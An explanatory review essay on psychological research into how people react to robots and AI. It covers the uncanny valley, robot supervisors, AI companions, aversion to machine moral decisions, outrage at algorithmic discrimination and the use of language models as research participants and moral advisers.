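If perceived feelings cause unease, persuading people that a robot has none should reduce that unease. Yam, Bigman and Gray tested this online with 782 Americans in *Reducing the uncanny valley by dehumanizing humanoid robots* (2021). Half first read that robots cannot feel pain, pleasure or love and are "merely a collection of cold silicon circuits." Everyone then watched the robot Kaspar, either with its humanlike face visible or with a mechanical appearance. The message reduced unease at the humanlike version from 2.90 to 2.27 on a seven-point scale. It made no significant difference to unease at the mechanical version and did not change how much agency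 people saw in either.

The researchers then repeated the experiment at the Henn na Hotel in Sasebo, Japan, where robots do most of the work. Over four days they recruited 349 guests. A research assistant welcomed the guests and told half of them that robots cannot feel. The guests then checked in with either a humanlike or a non-humanlike robot. Among those who met the humanlike robot, the message lowered unease from 3.93 to 3.14. It did not affect reactions to the other robot or how satisfied guests were with the check-in.

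Yam and colleagues warn that participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. This is a serious concern for the ratings of feeling, because the message had just given them the answer. Such guessing explains the unease ratings less well, because guests who wanted to please the researchers could have reported less unease about both kinds of robot. The hotel result is therefore the best support for Gray's explanation outside the laboratory, though the effect is modest.

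The experiment does not rule out Wang's account, because participants heard the message before they saw the robot. The message may have stopped them from attributing a mind that they would later have withdrawn. Giving participants the message after they had met the robot would help distinguish the two accounts.

Guests who heard the message were also less inclined to say that robots should have human rights (2.03 against 3.11 on a five-point scale). The researchers asked this only to check that the message had registered, but the result means that a script written to put customers at ease can also change their views about what deserves protection.

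### Robots that serve and robots that criticize

People sometimes respond more favorably to robots that seem to have feelings. In *Robots at work* (2021), Yam, Remus Ilies and colleagues, including Gray, studied guests at the same hotel and found that those who saw the robots as more humanlike were generally more satisfied. Perceived experience, not perceived agency, explained the link. Guests who attributed feelings to the robots also minded service failures less. A laboratory experiment with a service robot gave the same results.

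Among the 349 guests in the dehumanization study, by comparison, perceived experience was almost unrelated to satisfaction with the check-in robot (a correlation of 0.06), while perceived agency was clearly related to it (0.38). Guests who felt more unease were less satisfied (−0.29). The two studies set out to measure different things, but together they make it doubtful that hotels can reliably please guests by making robots seem to have feelings.

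People react differently to a robot that criticizes them, according to *When your boss is a robot* (Yam, Goh and colleagues, 2022). In a laboratory, a robot supervised 179 students at an Asian university through a football quiz and a passing game. The robot had an animated face, a male American voice and the name Paul for some students, and a blank screen, a mechanical voice and the name Robot 17,541 for the others. However well the students did, it told them that they had performed very badly and were dragging down their partner, who was secretly working for the researchers. Afterwards the students could turn a dial to divert power from the robot. According to the instructions, the highest setting, seven, would put it into "stasis, like a coma."

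Students attributed more agency to a robot named Paul than to one named Robot 17,541 (5.41 versus 4.92 on a seven-point scale). Those who saw more agency in the robot felt more abused by it, and those who felt more abused took away more of its power. Yam and colleagues conclude that a humanlike boss provokes more retaliation. They found the same links in a second study, in which 164 students watched the robot criticize someone else.

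But students did not retaliate more against the humanlike robot. The correlation between the robot's humanlike design and the power students took from it was 0.01 in the first study and 0.07 in the second, and neither differs reliably from zero. The design was also unrelated to how abusive the robot seemed. The evidence supports the narrower claim that people who see a critical robot as acting deliberately resent it more. The paper's subtitle goes further, describing workers as "more spiteful to robot supervisors that seem more human." Yam also goes further in a later article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, where he writes that participants reacted "much less negatively" to the mechanical robot.

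People probably react differently to the robot waiter and the robot boss because the two robots do different things to them, which leads them to care about different parts of the robot's mind. A customer whose order goes wrong may be kinder to a robot that seems to have feelings. Someone who has just been insulted wants to know whether the insult was deliberate, which is a question about agency. This fits the importance of intent in dyadic morality. The explanation is plausible, but no experiment here gave the same robot both jobs or had it praise some people and criticize others.

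### Machines as replacements

Gray, Yam and colleagues (2025) call machines "agents of replacement" in *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the *Handbook of Social Psychology*. They mean that people build machines to take over from other agents, usually humans or animals. Tractors replaced oxen, and robots now replace receptionists. People are therefore unsure whether to treat a machine as a tool or as a stand-in for the person who used to do the job. They are most unsure in what the chapter calls the "questionable zone," where a machine is more human than a simple device but not human enough to pass as a person. This idea extends the uncanny valley, which concerns a machine's appearance, to include what the machine does.

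The idea is broad enough to include pulleys, which don't upset people. To explain when replacement bothers people, the chapter uses an existing distinction between realistic threats, to jobs, wages or safety, and symbolic threats, to values or identity. People object less to robots that do dangerous work or fill jobs with too few applicants, which fits the idea of a realistic threat. A robot priest called Mindar poses a symbolic threat. Most visitors to its Japanese temple liked it, but those who heard it donated less than those who heard a human priest.

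The chapter reports an exception to the general dislike of replacement by machines. People would rather see someone else's job go to another human, but when they imagine losing their own, they would rather lose it to a robot, perhaps because being worse than a machine is less humiliating than being worse than a colleague.

Robots can make workers anxious even where the economic harm is unclear. In an SPSP article, Yam describes employees of a car manufacturer who felt less secure in their jobs the more they dealt with robots. This insecurity was associated with burnout and rudeness at work. Parts of the United States with the most robots also had the most people searching job sites, although unemployment there was no higher.

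In six studies published in 2020, Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Gray found signs that this anxiety can make people less hostile to each other. According to the handbook chapter's summary, people who worried more about robot workers worried less about human groups other than their own, and reminding people of robot workers reduced their prejudice. In an economic simulation, the presence of robots also reduced racial discrimination in wages. The proposed reason is that robots make all humans look like members of one group, so differences of race or religion seem smaller.

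The chapter also reports contrary findings. Exposure to automation has made people more negative about immigrants, and people whose jobs are at greater risk from automation oppose immigration more. Automation has also increased support for far-right parties in the United States and Europe. These results may differ because thinking about robots as a group is unlike fearing for one's own livelihood. A worker who expects to lose a job may see robots and immigrants as the same kind of threat. The hostile reactions are probably a better guide to how automation affects a society than reactions to a reminder of robots in an experiment, because they appear among people with something real to lose.

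How human the machines seem may matter as well. In *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, Dolan (2025) reports a series of experiments in which people who interacted with emotionally intelligent robots or virtual assistants saw the machines as more human and other people as less human. Robots can bring humans together only if they seem clearly different from humans, but companies are designing many of them to seem similar.

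### Emotional chatbots, then and now

In 2012 Gray and Wegner suggested that a faceless machine might unnerve people if it were "a sophisticated chatbot that conveys emotions." Such chatbots are now common, and many people seek them out. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) describes a separate survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organization. Most respondents with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives.

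The surveys do not directly test Gray and Wegner's prediction, though they seem to contradict it. Gray and Wegner predicted unease at machines that people believe can feel, and users may enjoy a chatbot's warmth without believing that it feels anything. Replika's very low rating for experience is consistent with this. The supercomputer in the 2012 study was also described as feeling hunger and fear itself, whereas a companion chatbot mostly talks about the user's feelings. The surveys do rule out the simpler idea that emotional language from a machine is enough to drive most young people away.

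People may also be getting used to such machines. The handbook chapter cites research by Kimberly Brink, Gray and Henry Wellman in which adults and older children found machines with feelings creepy, but younger children did not. If people learn this reaction as they grow up, a generation raised with talking machines might never learn it. Researchers could test this by asking people who use a companion chatbot how much they think it feels and how uneasy it makes them, and repeating the questions over several years.

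The Gallup survey also found that young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, although about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person. The survey cannot show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first. Earlier experiments found that lonely people see more mind in machines, so loneliness could lead people to AI companions even if the companions don't make them lonelier.

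## Trust, blame and advice when machines make moral decisions

People who enjoy talking to a machine may still not want it to decide whether a prisoner goes free or a child has a risky operation. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) describes nine studies of such decisions, with online participants mostly from the United States and Canada. Bigman and Gray proposed that people want a moral decision-maker to have a full mind, one that can both think and feel. In the 2007 survey, perceived experience predicted whom people wanted to protect. Bigman and Gray argue that it also affects whom people allow to make moral decisions, because sympathizing with others requires the ability to feel.

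### Letting a machine decide

In most of the studies, each participant read about either a human or a machine and rated how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to make the choice, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings were always higher for the human.

| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery, after which the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
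| The same surgery, after which the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

Participants still preferred the doctor when the computer made the same choice and the child recovered, which suggests that people don't object to machines simply because they expect them to choose badly. Another experiment compared the failed drone strike with a successful one. Success made both the officer and the computer more acceptable, but it did not significantly narrow the gap between them.

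Participants also rated the decision-maker's mind. The parole computer scored 2.73 for agency and 1.20 for experience, against 3.88 and 3.70 for a human committee. Bigman and Gray then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap in acceptability could be accounted for by the difference in perceived mind. They estimated that perceived mind accounted for about 60% of the gap for parole, mostly through agency, and over 80% for the failed drone strike, mostly through experience. When the surgery succeeded, only agency made a significant contribution.

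Both dimensions therefore seem to matter, though with no clear pattern across decisions. Mediation analysis also cannot establish cause. A computer differs from a committee in many ways besides its mind, such as whether anyone can question or dismiss it, and people may object to it for those reasons.

A stronger test is to change how much mind people perceive in the machine. Bigman and Gray had 240 people listen to the surgery computer, which either said in a flat voice that it had no emotions or said in an expressive voice that it did. The expressive voice raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but acceptability barely changed (2.43 against 2.29). Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine with feelings unnerved people, which canceled out the benefit. However, they did not measure unease, and with a score of only 1.95, participants still doubted that the computer felt much.

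Changing the description of a human officer had clearer effects. Participants found him more acceptable when the text described him as more able to think (3.27 against 2.71) or to feel (3.24 against 2.76). So people care about a decision-maker's mind, but the experiments did not show that they become more willing to let a machine decide when it seems more able to feel.

People were more willing to let the machine advise than decide. Of 100 people asked who should decide about the surgery, 64 chose a doctor advised by the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose the computer alone.

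A higher success rate helped the computer only when people compared it directly with a doctor. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. But when each participant rated only one of them, the higher success rate made no difference, even though everyone had read that doctors average 75%.

This may explain why other researchers find less aversion. *Efficiency Rather Than Fairness Wins For AI Decision-Making* describes a study at the University of California, Berkeley, in which 9,000 Americans chose between decision-makers for bail and loans. They saw performance figures for each option and mostly picked the better performer, with a slight preference for humans. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law journal article, reports that consumers preferred algorithms in a range of scenarios, largely because of cost, speed and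 accuracy. Lower stakes may also reduce aversion. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* covers an experiment in which over 60% of about 200 people in Britain and Germany chose an algorithm over a person to divide earnings between participants. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that they never tested non-moral decisions, so the aversion they found may not be specific to morality.

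### When a lack of motives helps

A machine that feels no compassion should also feel no hostility, so it could appeal to people who expect humans to treat them unfairly. Bigman, Yam and colleagues (2021) tested this during the COVID-19 pandemic in *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*. Participants imagined that they were severely short of breath and had to choose between two hospitals that were running out of equipment. A doctor decided which patients had priority at one hospital, and an algorithm decided at the other. About half the participants first read about inequality in who was catching or dying from the disease.

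In the largest study, with 1,060 Americans, reading about racial disparities raised participants' preference for the algorithm from 2.04 to 2.77 on a five-point scale. Among Black participants it rose from 2.02 to 3.09, just past the midpoint, and among white participants from 2.06 to 2.40. In Singapore, 416 students read about infections among low-paid migrant workers, and their preference rose from 1.96 to 2.41. The effect appeared among students who placed themselves low on the social ladder but not among those who placed themselves high.

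When 860 Americans had to pick one hospital, most still chose the doctor, but 26% of those who had read about inequality chose the algorithm, compared with 19% of those who had not. This difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or could not say whether the text had mentioned racial disparities. The same was true of the effect in another of the American studies. The results of the largest study and the Singapore study did not depend on exclusions.

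In *External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference*, Wu (2025) similarly found that blaming inequality on external causes made people favor algorithmic decisions in settings including health care and recruitment. The paper reports seven experiments with 961 people.

People have this preference because they believe algorithms are impartial, which can be false. Bigman and colleagues cite algorithms used to select patients for special treatment that systematically overlooked the needs of Black people. An algorithm can do this without a hostile motive by learning from records of unequal treatment.

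### Blame for discrimination

The belief that machines have no motives also affects how people react when a machine discriminates. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, published by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues in 2022, reports eight studies inspired by a hiring program that Amazon built and then scrapped. The program marked down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain."

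In one study, 770 Americans read that a company hired almost no women because either a human resources specialist or an algorithm had given female applicants low ratings. Participants' average outrage was 73 out of 100 at the specialist's actions and 61 at the algorithm's. They also saw less prejudice in the algorithm (59) than in the specialist (75), and this difference statistically accounted for the whole gap in outrage.

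The researchers had first tested 240 people, found no significant difference and then enlarged the sample, which raises the risk of a false positive. But they registered the extension before running it, and five further studies found the same pattern, including one with about 1,500 people in Britain. In the British study, the drop in outrage was clear among men but only borderline among women, the group the algorithm had discriminated against.

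Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap, so ignorance about technology does not explain the effect. Outrage also depended on the reputation of the algorithm's makers. It averaged 5.83 on a seven-point scale when they had a reputation for sexism, almost the same as for a human (5.85), and 4.96 when they had a reputation for equality.

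Contrary to another prediction, describing the algorithm as humanlike left outrage at 52, although it raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 out of 100. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people also forgive humanlike machines more easily. That is possible, but the result weakens the claim that perceived prejudice drives outrage. In *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) found the reverse of the original result. Across four studies with 1,252 participants, people thought that sexism motivated an algorithm more than a human who did the same thing. People evidently have no settled view of whether a program can be prejudiced.

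Less outrage at an algorithm does not always mean less outrage at the company that uses it. One of the eight studies measured anger at the company twice. Before learning of any discrimination, participants were angrier at a company that screened applicants by algorithm than at one that used a human (24 versus 11 out of 100). Afterwards the scores were 65 and 60, which is not a significant difference.

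The contrast was clearer for legal liability. In one study, 225 men read about rejected female applicants who sued a company for intentional discrimination. Support for holding the company liable averaged 67 out of 100 if a person had rated the applicants and 49 if an algorithm had. But participants had just read that the claim required proof of intent, so anyone who saw no prejudice in the algorithm had a legal reason to reject the claim. They might have judged the company differently under another rule in US employment law, which allows some claims over a practice's unequal effects without proof of intent.

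Asking whether an algorithm is prejudiced can therefore distract from what the company did. Its managers chose the program, decided how carefully to test it and kept using it while it rejected women. In a wider review, *How AI Reshapes Human Morality*, Guo, Su and colleagues (2025) conclude that people often blame AI more than humans for harm and use it as a scapegoat. This seems to contradict the hiring studies, but blame and outrage are different reactions, and in Gray's own account of robot responsibility, blame depends on how intentional the machine seems. Either reaction could shield the company, but rules requiring companies to test for unequal results would not depend on how people react.

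### Whom a self-driving car should spare

The largest survey of what people want from machines that make moral decisions is the Moral Machine, an online experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues. It collected 40 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people. In each dilemma, a self-driving car could not avoid killing someone, and the participant chose whom it should spare. The results, published in 2018, suggested that people would rather save women than men, the young than the old, and the rich than the poor.

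Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the format had produced this apparent preference for inequality, because participants had to choose one group and could not say that both counted equally. Bigman and Gray instead asked eight questions about general policies, such as whether programmers should make cars save children over elderly people, save elderly people over children, or treat their lives equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

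Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) defended their method in a reply. The Moral Machine varied nine features of the dilemmas at once, so they could estimate how much each mattered relative to the others. Ordinary surveys can do this for only a few features. Bigman and Gray had asked about one feature at a time, and about policies rather than particular accidents.

People who ignore age should, over many dilemmas, spare the old about as often as the young, so a forced choice does not automatically create a bias. But someone who has to choose, and sees little difference between two pedestrians except their age, may decide by age while opposing any law that told cars to do so. "Treat them equally" is also an easy survey answer, because it leaves open what the car should do. It could stay in its lane or choose at random, and people may dislike both. The two methods measure different things, and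 a government writing rules for cars would have reason to consult both. But the Moral Machine results do not show public support for ranking lives by wealth.

### Language models as research participants

Surveys like these need many people, and language models can answer the same questions almost for free. In *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (2023), Danica Dillion, Niket Tandon, Yuling Gu and Gray compared ratings of 464 moral scenarios by GPT-3.5, then a recent OpenAI model, with average human ratings. The correlation was 0.95. They suggested, with caveats, that models could be useful in some kinds of research, but did not propose that psychologists stop recruiting people.

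Ratings can correlate perfectly without matching. If people rate three acts at −4, 0 and 4 on average, and a model rates them at −2, 0 and 2, the correlation is 1 although the model's judgments are half as strong. A wide range of scenarios also makes a high correlation easier to get, since almost anyone would rank murder below helping a neighbor.

Averages also hide disagreement. If half the population rates abortion at −4 and the other half at 4, the average is 0, a rating that nobody gave. A model that answers 0 matches the average but cannot help a researcher understand why the two halves disagree. This seriously limits the use of such models in Gray's own work on how political opponents differ over who is vulnerable to harm.

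To simulate people in an experiment, a model must also react to changes in the text as they would. In 2025, Sarah Schröder and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* by making slight changes to the wording of moral scenarios that greatly changed their meaning. The models' ratings then differed noticeably from people's. This was true even of Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments.

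Molly Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, raised a broader objection in a talk described in *How did we come to expect so much from AI machines* (Ross, 2026). Crockett argues that computerized studies capture only a sliver of human behavior because they leave out context, identity and the body. For example, a study may measure generosity by giving participants $10 that they can share with an anonymous stranger. People show generosity in many other ways, so a model that predicts the result has not captured human generosity. Crockett calls thinking otherwise an illusion of generalizability.

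This criticism also applies to studies of people, including the dictator game with bots and the short stories about surgery computers. It shows that success on such tasks reveals little about the rest of human life, not that models predict the tasks badly. GPT-3.5 is now outdated, and newer models may handle reworded scenarios better. Researchers would still have to check a model against people in each new setting, and so recruit the participants it would replace.

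### Language models as moral advisers

A model can also give moral advice without imitating anyone. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. In another study in the paper, Americans preferred a GPT model's explanations of moral judgments to those written by a representative sample of Americans.

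"Correct" here means that readers thought the advice was correct. Moral dilemmas have no authoritative answers to check the advice against, and readers may mistake a fluent, even-handed style for good judgment. A newspaper columnist also has to hold readers' interest, while a private adviser does not. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models may give better or worse advice, but the study shows that a model of that period could already satisfy readers as well as a respected column did.

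People may agree with an AI's moral advice and still distrust the AI. Myers and Everett ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants for *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* and found that participants trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. Participants expected the AI to be more utilitarian, meaning more willing to sacrifice one person for the greater good, and they distrusted both human and AI advisers who reasoned that way. Even those who agreed with an AI's advice expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser. Letting a machine make the decision requires more trust than taking its advice. In the 2018 surgery study, most people wanted the computer's advice, but almost nobody wanted it to decide alone.

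Advice can also influence people in ways that their ratings of it do not show. According to Guo and colleagues, immoral suggestions from an AI can make people more deceptive, but moral advice does not reliably make them more honest. Most of the young people in Gallup's survey had asked AI for advice, so developers need to study what users do after reading it as well as how highly they rate it.
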